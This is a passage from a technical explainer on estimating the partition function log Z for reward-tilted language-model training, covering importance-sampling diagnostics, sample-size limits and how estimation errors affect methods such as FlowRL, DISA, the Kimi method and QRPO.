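A large enough error in log Z can make a measured divergence negative, although a true divergence never is. In the pass-or-fail problem, a policy identical to the target would have a measured divergence of −4.8 nats on average, instead of 0, if log Z were estimated from eight base-model samples. If both bounds on log Z are available, it is safer to use the upper bound to compute KL(q‖π\*) and the lower bound to compute KL(π\*‖q). Apart from sampling noise, both measurements then overestimate how far the policy is from the target.

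## How can one tell whether an estimate can be trusted?

No calculation on the sampled weights alone can prove that an estimate of log Z is accurate, because the weights carry no information about responses missing from the sample. In the earlier pass-or-fail problem, with a pass rate of 1% and β = 10, most batches of eight contain no correct answer. All eight weights are then 1, and the estimate is 0 instead of 5.40, even though the effective sample size is 8, the highest possible, and the sample variance is zero.

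### Effective sample size and estimated variance

The effective sample size (ESS) is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If we estimate CV² from the sample, the typical relative error of Ẑ works out as

√(1/ESS − 1/n),

so the effective sample size and the estimated variance contain the same information. The table applies them to several batches from the pass-or-fail problem.

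| Batch | Error of log Ẑ | Effective sample size | Estimated relative error of Ẑ | Share of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 samples, none correct | −5.40 | 8 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 8 samples, 1 correct | +2.52 | 1.0 | 94% | 99.97% |
| 100 samples, none correct | −5.40 | 100 | 0% | 1% |
| 100 samples, 1 correct | 0.00 | 1.0 | 99% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 samples, 10 correct | 0.00 | 10.1 | 31% | 10% |

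A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate. The batch of 100 with one correct answer happens to give exactly the right value, but a second correct answer would have doubled Ẑ. A high effective sample size shows only that the sampled responses have similar weights.

Sanz-Alonso suggests another version for weights with infinite variance, which divides n by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. (The formula printed in his paper has a stray factor of 1/n in the exponent.) Eight equal weights again give 8.

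Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the estimated variance is unsound in principle as a test of convergence. They prove that for any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, below a limit that depends only on ε, at which the estimated variance of Ẑ/Z falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The sample size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large. The theorem has no direct practical use, because the limit is about 2 × 10^303 for ε = 0.1. They also have no proof for self-normalised versions, which people use because Z is unknown. The estimated error in the table is self-normalised, and it fails whenever a batch contains no correct answer.

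Their coin-flip example, which needs thousands of samples, shows the problem at ordinary sample sizes. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one sample to a million, even where the estimate was still far from the true value.

### The share of the largest weight

As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose q_n, the expected ratio of the largest weight to the sum of all n weights. One can estimate it by averaging this ratio over many batches of n samples. They suggest accepting n once q_n is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin-flip example, q_n correctly showed that small samples had not converged. For Knuth's grid paths, it was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, fairly small around 10,000 and tiny at 100,000.

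The largest of n weights has a share of at least 1/n of the total, so with 100 or fewer samples this share cannot fall below 0.01. This rules out eight samples. In the pass-or-fail problem, q_n is about 0.49 at n = 100, even though the share is only 1% in the 37% of batches that contain no correct answer. The share therefore has to be averaged over batches, which takes many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis used 500 batches for each n in the coin-flip example. Here, 500 batches of 100 would contain about 500 correct answers, and pooling the batches would give Z to within about 4%.

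The test fails when successes are rarer. If the pass rate is one in a million and β is 20, log Z is 6.19. With batches of 1,000, q_n is about 0.002, well below the threshold, but 99.9% of batches give an estimate of 0 for log Z. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which the proposal is uniform over N points and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. If n is large but far below N, q_n is small and the estimate is only about half of Z.

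They prove that q_n must be small whenever the estimate is accurate. They prove the converse only under extra conditions, and their main result covers large systems in which the average reward does not jump as the tilt increases. A pass-or-fail reward comes close to such a jump. If the pass rate before tilting is one in a million, increasing the tilt from 11.8 to 15.8 raises the tempered distribution's pass rate from 12% to 88%.

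### The tail of the weights

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a curve to the largest weights to judge how much still larger ones might matter. Above a threshold u, the curve is the generalised Pareto distribution,

P(w > u + y | w > u) = (1 + k·y/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale and the tail index k measures how heavy the tail is. As *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes, the m-th moment is finite if k is below 1/m. The variance is therefore infinite for k above 1/2, and the mean, which is Z, is infinite for k of 1 or more.

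The fitted value, k̂, is the diagnostic. Vehtari and colleagues found importance sampling very stable for k̂ below 1/3. From 0.5 to about 0.7, smoothing the largest weights by replacing them with values expected from the fitted curve still gave useful estimates. Above 0.7, convergence was impractically slow and the error estimates were unreliable. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to analysing gravitational-wave data, uses the same cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7. It adds that a negative k̂ indicates a tail lighter than a Pareto tail.

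This diagnostic is well suited to heavy-tailed rewards. If the base model is the proposal and the reward exceeds t with probability e^(−t/K), as in the earlier example, then k is exactly βK. At β = 0.75/K, the true variance is infinite, but the sample variance is finite in every batch. Given enough samples, k̂ would be close to 0.75, which is above the warning level.

In the Gaussian example, where βr has a standard deviation of 4, the weights have finite moments of every order, so the limiting tail index is zero. But over the range that 3,000 samples cover, the tail resembles a Pareto tail with k between about 1.0 and 1.8. The diagnostic would correctly flag the estimate, although it would be wrong to infer from a k̂ above 1 that Z is infinite. With 10 million samples, the estimate is usually within 10 or 20% of Z, but k is still between about 0.7 and 1.1 in the fitted range. A high k̂ is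 therefore a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the estimate is bad.

Eight samples are too few for Pareto smoothing. Vehtari and colleagues fit the curve to the largest n/5 or 3√n weights, whichever is fewer, which for n = 8 is 1.6 weights. To steady the fit in small samples, they also average the estimated shape, k̂, with a preset value of 0.5 that counts as ten observations, so here the preset value would make up about 85% of the average. If no response passes, a larger batch doesn't help, because all the weights are equal and the tail has no shape to fit. Smoothing can't make up for a missing response, because the method caps the smoothed weights at the largest weight in the sample.

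### A lower limit that always holds

The earlier bound on overestimates, which comes from Markov's inequality, also gives a lower limit on log Z:

log Ẑ − log(1/δ) ≤ log Z with probability at least 1 − δ.

Subtracting 3.0 nats from the estimate gives a lower limit on log Z with 95% confidence. This limit holds for any reward, sample size and proposal, provided the weights are correct. In the pass-or-fail problem, a batch of eight with one correct answer gives a lower limit of 7.92 − 3.00 = 4.92, which is below the true value of 5.40. A batch with no correct answer gives −3.00, which is valid but useless because log Z cannot be negative when rewards are 0 or 1.

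The limit still holds under top-p sampling with correct truncated probabilities, but it may fail if the weights use the wrong temperature.

Using several independent batches can tighten the lower limit on log Z. The probability that all m estimates exceed log Z by at least b is at most e^(−mb), so it is enough to subtract log(1/δ)/m from the smallest estimate. With five batches and δ = 0.05, this is 0.6 nats. Keeping the largest of ten estimates instead requires subtracting log(10/δ), or 5.3 nats.

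### An upper limit needs a cap on the reward

A batch of failures limits the pass rate, though only loosely. If the pass rate is p, eight failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^8, which drops to 5% at p = 0.31. This is the 95% upper limit on the pass rate. Since no response can earn more than 1, it gives

Z ≤ 0.69 + 0.31 × 22,026 ≈ 6,900, so log Z ≤ 8.8.

The batch that gave an estimate of 0 with zero estimated error is therefore compatible with any log Z from 0 to 8.8. At β = 15 the range is 0 to 13.8. Showing that log Z is below 0.1 nats at β = 10 would require about 630,000 samples, all of them failures.

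With 1,000 samples and 10 correct answers, the 95% lower and upper limits on the pass rate are 0.54% and 1.69%. The corresponding limits on log Z are 4.8 and 5.9. For graded rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser upper limit. With the base model as proposal, it bounds Z with 95% confidence by

Ẑ + (e^β − 1)·√(3.0/(2n)),

which here gives log Z ≤ 7.0.

If the samples come from a proposal q other than the base model π0, the weights also contain the ratio π0/q, which usually has no useful maximum. Drawing a fraction s of the samples from the base model, and using the mixture's probability in the denominator of every weight, limits each weight to at most exp(β·r_max)/s. Exact target samples, where available, provide the other kind of upper bound described earlier.

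### Why no formula can do much better

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that this difficulty affects every method that relies on samples alone. They start from an inequality that holds for any bounded function f:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp(f)].

The two sides are equal when P is the target, Q is the base model, and f is βr. The last term is then log Z, so measuring the KL divergence this way requires an estimate of log Z.

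Their argument uses the fact that n samples miss an event of probability 1/n at least a quarter of the time. Suppose f ranges from 0 to F and is 0 for every sample from Q. If f were F on an unseen event of probability 1/n, log E_Q[exp(f)] would be at least F − log n, so a high-confidence upper limit must be at least this large. With eight samples and F = 10, this gives 7.9 nats, not far below the 8.8 we got from the pass rate. Doubling the sample size lowers F − log n by only 0.69 nats.

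McAllester and Stratos then prove a general theorem. Suppose a method computes a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) from n samples of Q and full knowledge of P, and that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair of distributions. Then with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the bound is at most log n.

The proof replaces Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/n and from Q otherwise. The divergence of P from this mixture is at most log n. With probability at least 1/4, n samples from the mixture include no draws from P, in which case they have the same distribution as n samples from Q. So a method that must be correct for the mixture can only rarely return more than log n for Q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result for the case where both distributions are known only through samples.

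The largest divergence we can certify with n samples is thus log n, which matches the earlier rule that an accurate estimate needs about exp(KL) samples. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because we can compute the proposal's probability for any response, but we still don't know the rewards of unsampled responses. Suppose every response in a set with total base probability 1/n earns the maximum reward. At least a quarter of batches of n samples miss this set, so an upper limit that is wrong at most 5% of the time can be wrong in at most a fifth of those batches.

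McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier claim that a polynomial number of samples is enough. The proof of that claim applied Hoeffding's inequality to the exponential of a variable but used the range of the variable itself. The correct sample size grows exponentially with that range, which is also why the upper limit given above for graded rewards contains e^β.

Prior knowledge of the reward can give better bounds, because the theorem covers only methods that must work for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos add that estimators without guarantees may still be useful in practice.

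### How Wang and colleagues chose eight samples

Wang and colleagues tested their choice of sample size on about 500 mathematics prompts. They grouped the training prompts into eight clusters by topic similarity and sampled from each cluster. For each prompt, they drew a pool of 32 solutions from the stronger model and treated the pool's estimate, Ẑ_32, as if it were the true Z. They repeatedly drew smaller subsets from the pool, without replacement, and compared the subsets' estimates with Ẑ_32.

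Increasing the number of sampled solutions from two to eight reduced the mean variance of log Ẑ by about 75% and the median relative deviation from Ẑ_32 by about 50%. Going from eight to sixteen doubled the sampling but lowered the deviation by only about three more percentage points. With four or fewer solutions, the deviation exceeded 80% on some prompts, but most of these extreme cases disappeared with eight. Wang and colleagues concluded that eight was the best compromise between computation and accuracy.

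Most of this improvement would occur with almost any pool. When M weights are drawn without replacement from 32, the variance of their average is proportional to 1/M − 1/32. It therefore falls by 80% from M = 2 to M = 8, whatever the weights are, and would reach zero at M = 32 even if the pool's estimate were far from Z. The variance of log Ẑ follows the same rule when relative errors are small, so the observed 75% drop is close to what larger subsets would produce on their own. The deviation from Ẑ_32, which the paper calls a relative bias, is mostly sampling noise, because Ẑ_M averaged over all subsets equals Ẑ_32 exactly.

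A response missing from the pool is also missing from every subset. If we ran this test on our pass-or-fail problem with the base model as proposal, 72% of pools would contain no correct answer. In those pools, every subset would give the same estimate as the full pool, and all the estimates would be 5.40 nats too low. A stronger model finds more correct answers, but any group of solutions that it produces less than about 2% of the time is more likely than not to be absent from a pool of 32. The missing solutions may be the ones most probable under the base model, and those can dominate Z. The test does show that 32 solutions would have given labels similar to those from eight, which helps in deciding how many solutions to sample from this proposal.

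Wang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict log Ẑ from the prompt. Its mean squared error on held-out prompts was about 0.005 whether the labels came from a strong proposal or a much weaker one, although the weaker one led to far worse policies. They attribute the worse policies to noisier labels. But independent noise in the held-out labels adds its variance to the expected squared error, so if the error is in squared nats, the typical noise was at most about 0.07 nats. Consistently wrong labels would fit the low error better. For example, if every batch contained only failures, every label would be 0 and the network could predict the labels perfectly.

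### A practical procedure

Four checks can expose most of these failures at moderate cost.

1. **Use a second proposal.** It should make different mistakes from the first. For example, if the base model rarely solves a problem, one can add a hint to its prompt and sample from that. The weights still use the probability of each response without the hint in the numerator. If the hint raises the pass rate to 50%, eight samples miss every correct answer only 0.4% of the time. When the two estimates disagree, the higher one is usually closer, because large overestimates are rare. If they are 0 and 5.3, subtracting log(2/0.05) = 3.7 from the higher one shows with 95% confidence that log Z is at least 1.6.

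2. **Double the number of samples.** The expected estimate never falls as n grows, so a systematic rise reveals bias. A single prompt is not enough to see it. In the pass-or-fail problem, 85% of batches of sixteen still contain no correct answer. Averaged over a thousand such prompts, however, the estimate rises from about 0.61 to 1.08, with noise below 0.1. The rise does not measure the remaining bias, which is 4.3 nats here. If the bias were shrinking in proportion to 1/n, it would be equal to the rise.

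3. **Report the largest weight's share of the total.** A share near 1 means that the estimate depends on a single response. A share of exactly 1/n means that all the weights are equal, which may be because no response succeeded. With pass-or-fail rewards, the number of passing responses should therefore accompany the estimate. Beh and colleagues point out that if the expected number of successes stays at c as n grows, the chance of having none tends to e^(−c). Even with three expected successes, about 5% of batches contain none.

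4. **Test the same code on a reward with a known Z.** At β = 0, Z is 1 for any proposal, so the average of π0/q should be close to 1. An average above 20 has at most a 5% chance of occurring if the probabilities are correct, so it points to a scoring mistake. An average far below 1 means that the proposal misses typical base-model responses, which may be harmless if those responses earn low rewards. A harder test gives a reward of 1 to responses that begin with certain tokens and 0 to the rest. The base model's next-token probabilities give the exact pass rate p, and Z is 1 − p + p·e^β. By choosing tokens with a total probability of 1%, one can reproduce the pass-or-fail problem and see how often eight samples return 0. This tests the code and the sample size, but not whether the proposal can find rare solutions that depend on a long chain of correct steps.

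## What does an error in the estimate do to a training run?

An error in the estimate of log Z shifts the training target of every response to a prompt by the same amount. If the training responses come from the current policy, the shift cancels on average and only adds noise. If they come from an older policy or another model, it pushes the probabilities of all the sampled responses up or down together.

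### The squared loss

Regression methods train a policy π by minimising

L(π) = E[(log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − β r(x,y) + c(x))²],

where c is the estimate of log Z for the prompt. If c equals log Z, the loss is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If c = log Z + η, the loss asks for

π(y|x) = π\*(y|x)·e^−η

for every response. These requested probabilities sum to e^−η. With an estimate that is 3 nats too low, they sum to about 20. No policy can meet such a request, so training settles on a compromise that depends on which responses it samples.

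### One correct answer in eight

In the earlier pass-or-fail problem, with a pass rate of 1% and β = 10, a correct answer is 22,026/221.3, or about 100, times as probable under the target as under the base model. Suppose that a batch of eight base-model samples contains one correct answer. The factor that the loss trains the model toward depends on how we estimate Z.

| Estimate of Z | Requested factor, correct answer | Requested factor, wrong answer |
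|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.5 | 0.0045 |
| The other seven samples | 22,026 | 0.0003 |
| All eight samples | 8.0 | 0.0004 |

The seven samples other than the correct answer all have weight 1, so their average is 1 and the loss trains the model to raise the correct answer's probability by the full factor of e^10, or about 22,026. The base model gives correct answers 1% of the time, so raising the probability of every correct answer by that factor would give a total probability of about 220.

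Including the sample itself in the average limits the target factor in the loss to at most n, because the average of n positive weights is at least 1/n of any one of them. With eight samples, the target factor can never exceed 8, although the correct factor is 100.

Xu and colleagues leave each sample out of its own estimate. This makes the estimate independent of the response it is applied to, which matters for the cancellation described below, but the estimate is still too low on average. As a result, the requested log-factor averages 9.45 instead of 4.60 for a correct answer, and −0.55 instead of −5.40 for a wrong one. A policy fitted to unlimited batches of this kind from the base model would pass 46% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the target, so the bias alone makes the update too small. The overly large updates come from single batches, where the requested factor for a rare correct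 answer can be 22,026.

### When the error cancels

Training code usually samples a batch of responses and then differentiates the loss with those responses held fixed. If the responses come from the current policy, the expected gradient is

2·E_π[(log(π/π\*) + η)·∇ log π] = 2·∇KL(π‖π\*) + 2η·E_π[∇ log π].

The last average is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the constant has no effect on the expected update. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a constant a baseline. Depending on its value, it can reduce or increase the noise in the updates.

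The cancellation fails when the responses come from another distribution μ, since E_μ[∇ log π] is generally not zero. An estimate that is too high then lowers the probability of every sampled response, and one that is too low raises it. This happens even in training that nominally uses the policy's own samples, because developers often make several updates on one batch. After the first update, the batch comes from an outdated policy.

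Dividing the loss by response length also prevents the cancellation. The leftover term becomes 2η·∇E_π[1/length], so training favours short responses when the constant is too low and long ones when it is too high.

Wang and colleagues give a small example in which a wrong constant moves the optimum. A model has two responses with base probability 1/2 each and rewards of log 2 and 0, and β is 1. The target probabilities are then 2/3 and 1/3. If the constant is 2 nats too low, the loss at the target, averaged over the policy's own responses, is 4. A policy that gives the better response 90% of the time has a lower loss, 3.63. The reason is that the loss can be written as

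L(π) = E_π[(log(π/π\*))²] + 2η·KL(π‖π\*) + η².

When η is negative, the middle term lowers the loss as the policy moves away from the target. Close to the target, the first term is about twice the KL divergence, so the loss is roughly η² + 2(1 + η)·KL(π‖π\*). An estimate that is more than 1 nat too low therefore makes the target a local maximum of the loss instead of a minimum. In the example, a policy that always gives the worse response has the lowest loss, 0.81.

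This is consistent with the cancellation, because the loss in the example falls partly as the policy changes which responses it samples, and code that holds the samples fixed leaves out that effect. But it means that a falling loss is not evidence of progress when the constant is wrong.

### Replacing log Z with the mean reward

Moonshot AI's training method for its language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 replaces log Z with β times the mean reward of the sampled responses. Each round of training uses the latest policy, π_t, as both the base model and the proposal, so this substitute is the mean-log estimate, which is on average 5.30 nats too low in the pass-or-fail problem.

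Xu and colleagues worked out what the method optimises, assuming unlimited samples and a policy that can represent any distribution. Let u be the log-factor log(π/π_t) for a response and r̄ the mean reward. The loss asks for u = β(r − r̄), but the probabilities must still sum to one. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

u + β²λ·e^u = β(r − r̄),

where λ is a constant for the prompt, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The term with e^u is negligible for responses that become less probable, but it grows quickly for those that become more probable, and holds them back. Xu and colleagues write the solution with the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w.

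They then prove that the same policy maximises

E_π[r] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_t) − (λβ/2)·χ²(π‖π_t),

where χ²(π‖π_t) = E_π_t[(π/π_t − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence. Using the wrong constant is thus equivalent to using the right one with an extra penalty on large changes in probability. For the target, this divergence equals the CV² of the weights when π_t is the proposal, so the penalty discourages exactly the large probability ratios that make Z hard to estimate.

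In the pass-or-fail problem, solving the equation gives λ ≈ 0.0026. One round multiplies the probability of correct answers by 26 and that of wrong answers by 0.75, which raises the pass rate from 1% to 26%. The exact constant would raise the pass rate to 99.5% in one round.

The chi-squared penalty for moving all the probability onto correct answers is larger on harder prompts. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the tilt is very strong, the penalty's coefficient λβ/2 approaches p(1 − p)/2, where p is the current pass rate, and the coefficient of the KL penalty approaches zero. The move produces a chi-squared divergence of (1 − p)/p, so the total penalty is (1 − p)²/2. This is almost half a reward point on a problem the policy rarely solves and close to zero on an easy one.

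Xu and colleagues find that, under a strong tilt, one round multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by about e^(−βp) when the mean reward replaces log Z, and by about e^(−β)/p when log Z is exact. At a pass rate of p = 1%, cutting wrong answers by a factor of 100 therefore takes β ≈ 460 with the mean reward and only 9.2 with the exact log Z.

### Why the cruder constant trains better

With few samples, the mean reward varies much less from batch to batch than log Ẑ does. For eight samples in the pass-or-fail problem, β times the mean reward has a standard error of 0.35 nats, while log Ẑ is 0 in most batches and at least 7.92 nats in the rest.

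Using the mean reward still produces extreme targets for correct answers. In the batch with one correct answer, the other seven have a mean reward of zero, so the target for the correct answer is again a factor of 22,026. The two versions differ on the wrong answers. For each of them, the other seven samples include the correct answer, so the target change is −8.05 nats with log Z and −1.43 nats with the mean reward.

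At the start of a round, the mean-reward requests in a batch add up to zero, with +10 for the correct answer and −1.43 for each of the seven wrong ones. The log Z requests add up to −46. The effect of this imbalance averages out over fresh samples, as a baseline's effect should, but it makes each update noisier. On outdated samples, it lowers the probability of nearly every sample in the batch. By this reasoning, even the exact log Z is a poor baseline at the start of a round, since its requests average −5.3 nats per sample.

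Xu and colleagues derive error bounds that support the same conclusion. With fewer than about 1/p samples, the squared error of the log Z targets can be as large as β². With many more samples, it falls to about (1 − p)/(pn), and the log Z version becomes the more accurate of the two under a strong tilt. In simulations at β = 20 with pass rates from 1% to 20%, the log Z targets were much less accurate when both the pass rate and the number of samples were small.

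The experiments applied the method to competition mathematics with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Each round sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems and then made 16 updates on them, so most updates used samples from an earlier version of the model. The rewards were −1 and 1, and β ranged from 10 to 200, equivalent to 20 to 400 with rewards of 0 and 1. The main comparison was with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that compares each reward with the average of its group and clips large updates. Scores are the average percentage of correct solutions over 32 attempts per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

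| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Fresh samples for every update | 18.5 | – |
| Mean reward, β = 200 | 19.6 | – |
| Mean reward, β = 100 | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| Mean reward, β = 50 | 19.6 | – |
| Mean reward, β = 10 | – | 44.0 |

The mean-reward method clearly beat GRPO on both models, but only tied with GSPO on the larger one. On the smaller model, it did about as well as training with fresh samples, and the three settings of β differed by 2 points in no consistent order, so a gap of 1 or 2 points means little. The method was faster than fresh sampling because generating responses in large batches reduced the total time per token from 0.057 to 0.013 milliseconds.

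The version with an estimated log Z was highly unstable on Qwen2.5-7B and could collapse even with a much weaker tilt. This comparison bears most directly on the partition function because the two losses differ only in the constant. At least with 16 samples per problem and outdated batches, a noisy estimate of the right constant can be worse than a steady estimate of the wrong one.

### Learning the constant during training

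FlowRL, a method published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, trains a second network to predict log Z from the prompt. It updates this network and the policy together on the same squared loss. For a fixed policy, the value of c that minimises the loss over the policy's own responses is

c = E_π[β r − log(π/π0)] = log Z − KL(π‖π\*).

The network therefore learns the mean-log estimate for the current policy. If training starts from the base model, this estimate is initially β times the mean reward, as in the Kimi method, and it rises towards log Z only as the policy approaches the target. Xu and colleagues mention a simpler variant by Bartoldson and colleagues (2025), which computes the same average from each group of responses and needs no second network.

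The learned constant can also serve as a measure of difficulty. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, replace the base model in FlowRL's loss with the policy that generated the latest batch, π_old. The best constant is then

c = β·p_old + KL(π_old‖π),

where p_old is that policy's pass rate on the prompt. In their training runs the KL term, divided by β, averaged less than 0.004, so they drop it and read c/β as the pass rate. At each step they pick the prompts whose predicted pass rate is closest to 50%, which earlier work had found the most useful for learning. They also replay correct answers to prompts where the prediction was furthest off.

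Kim and colleagues report relative gains in single-attempt AIME scores of up to 29% over GRPO and up to 40% over FlowRL. The gains come from the prompt selection and the replay together.

The formula holds for the constant that minimises the loss, which differs from the usual partition function. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate and β = 10, the true log Z divided by β is 0.54. If the network had learned the true log Z, this very hard prompt would look ideal for training.

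### Estimating the constant before training

Wang and colleagues object to learning log Z during training because errors in the network's estimates affect the policy's updates, and because the shared loss doesn't separately measure how accurate those estimates are. Their method, DISA, has three stages.

1. For each of 17,000 mathematics problems, a much stronger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, writes eight solutions, and the log-mean-exp formula turns their weights into an estimate of log Z.
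2. A small network with one hidden layer of 64 units learns to predict these estimates from a numerical representation of the prompt. This smooths out some of the noise in single estimates.
3. The network is then frozen, and its prediction takes the place of log Z while the policy trains on its own responses.

The mathematics scores below are averages over six benchmarks with eight attempts per problem.

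| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| GSPO | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| FlowRL | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| DISA | 33.5 | 65.5 |

DISA's lead over FlowRL is too small to count as evidence that its estimates are better. On Qwen3-4B-Base, DISA did better than FlowRL on four benchmarks and worse on two, and its largest gain, 5.9 points, was on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Another table in the same paper gives DISA a score of 61.3 instead of 65.5 on the same model and benchmarks, an unexplained difference six times as large as its lead over FlowRL.

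DISA reached 61.3, compared with 47.5 for ordinary fine-tuning on the stronger model's correct solutions. DISA used those solutions only to estimate log Z, but it also trained on the policy's own responses, scored by a checker. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the benefit of reinforcement learning than about the role of log Z.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of solution strategies from 1 to 5. DISA scored 3.72, FlowRL 3.40, GRPO 3.02 and GSPO 2.97, compared with 3.90 for the untrained model. The judge's instructions define the scores for sets of 16 solutions, but each set had only eight. Eight solutions with the same approach would score 3 under those instructions, so the scores near 3 may reflect almost no variety.

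### Did noisy estimates cause the drop to 37.1?

When Wang and colleagues replaced the stronger model with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is about one-sixtieth the size, DISA's score on Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 65.5 to 37.1. On two of the six benchmarks, the policy scored lower than the untrained model. They attribute the drop to higher variance in the estimates of log Z.

Their measurements make this unlikely, because the network's prediction error is so low that the noise can be at most about 0.07 nats, as calculated earlier. They also prove that estimates with a root-mean-square error of σ change the loss L by at most σ² + 2σ·√L. With σ = 0.07, a loss of 1 changes by at most 0.15. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a 28-point drop, given that FlowRL and the Kimi method train well with constants that start out several nats too low.

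A systematic error would fit the evidence better. Batches with no correct answer could cause one, and so could the way DISA scales rewards. In its theory, each response has a fixed reward, but the implementation subtracts the batch's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the stronger model solves a problem seven times in eight, and the policy solves it once in eight. A correct answer then has a scaled reward of 0.38 in the stronger model's batch and 2.65 in the policy's batch. The difference in scaled reward between correct and wrong answers is the same in both batches, so the two scales define the same target, but at β = 15 their values of log Z differ by 34 nats. Changing the proposal changes its pass rates, which shifts log Z by similar amounts.

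The low prediction error is puzzling. Whole-response log-ratios between a small base model and a much larger one can easily vary by tens of nats from prompt to prompt, and would be hard to predict to within 0.07 with a small network. The code may have averaged the log-ratios over tokens, which could explain the low error but would mean that the result is not an estimate of Z.

Two simple checks could distinguish these explanations. The first is to compare the average estimates from the two proposals, which would reveal any systematic shift. The second is to add random noise to the stronger model's estimates and train again. If variance is the cause, the score should fall in the same way.

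In code generation with Qwen2.5-7B, raising β from 15 to 20 reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 31.8% to 13.8%, while lowering it to 10 made little difference (30.9%). Wang and colleagues attribute this second failure to variance as well. But once correct answers account for nearly all of Z, raising β multiplies their weights and Z by the same factor, so CV² hardly changes. Other effects of a larger β, such as larger targets and gradients, could also explain the collapse.

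### Why four samples did as well as 128

Kruszewski and colleagues found no clear benefit from a better estimate of Z. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. The target was the base model conditioned on a correct proof, so Z was the base model's pass rate. In one version they estimated Z during training from the four responses already sampled for each problem, and in the other they computed it beforehand from 128 base-model samples. They kept the first version because it required less computation.

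The base model proved 55% of the test theorems per attempt on average, so these problems were much easier for it than the ones that cause trouble elsewhere. At that pass rate, four samples estimate Z to within about 45%, and all four fail only 4% of the time, compared with 96% at a pass rate of 1%.

An error in Z also does less harm in their method. A response's score is

min((π\*/π)^(1−α) − 1, 10),

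where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between covering every kind of correct proof (near 0) and concentrating on reliable ones (near 1). The update uses each score minus the average score of the other responses to the same problem. A wrong proof has π\* = 0 and scores −1 whatever the value of Z. For a correct proof, Z appears only as the factor Z^−(1−α), so an error in Z changes how much a problem influences the policy, without reversing the preference for correct proofs. If Z is ten times too small, the factor is 5.6 times too large at α = 0.25 but only 0.2% too large at α = 0.999. In the squared loss, by contrast, an error in log Z adds the same amount to the target of every response, right or wrong.

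When the estimate comes from the same four responses, the ratio π\*/π cannot exceed 4, as explained earlier, so the limit of 10 has no effect. With a precomputed Z, the ratio can be much larger, and the limit caps it at 10. Both versions keep rare successes from dominating an update. If all four responses fail, their scores are equal, so the problem contributes nothing to the update however wrong the estimate is.

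The method also estimates Z again from new responses each time a problem comes up, and more of those responses are correct as the policy improves. A frozen estimate, by contrast, repeats the same error each time. The finding that four samples are enough is therefore compatible with DISA's drop to 37.1. That finding applies to problems of moderate difficulty, a loss in which Z only rescales the update, and errors that vary from step to step.

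### Rewards with a known partition function

A\*-PO, a method from 2025, also estimates log Z before training, but it uses several responses per prompt from the base model instead of responses from a stronger model. It then trains the policy on the squared loss with one fresh response per prompt. A group average would need several responses per prompt to work as a baseline, so estimating log Z in advance saves a lot of sampling during training. Because the fresh responses come from the current policy, an error in log Z mostly adds noise. On prompts the base model almost never solves, the estimates have the same downward bias as before.

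Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) removes the need to estimate Z by changing the reward. It replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the share of base-model responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of base-model responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for every prompt

Z = ∫ e^(βu) du = (e^β − 1)/β, with u running from 0 to 1.

At β = 10, log Z is exactly 7.70.

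The quantile must still be estimated from samples. With eight base-model responses for comparison, its standard error can reach 0.18, which at β = 10 is an error of 1.8 nats in β times the reward. Unlike an error in log Z, this error differs between responses, so no baseline can cancel it.

The target changes too, because a quantile depends only on a response's rank. At β = 10, the best 1% of base-model responses get a total probability of 1 − e^−0.1, or 9.5%, under the new target, however much better they are than the rest. Pass-or-fail rewards also violate the assumption about ties. If we broke the ties at random, the new target for the problem with a 1% pass rate would pass 9.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% under the original reward. Reaching 99% would take a β of about 460, the same β at which the mean-reward method cuts wrong answers by a factor of 100.
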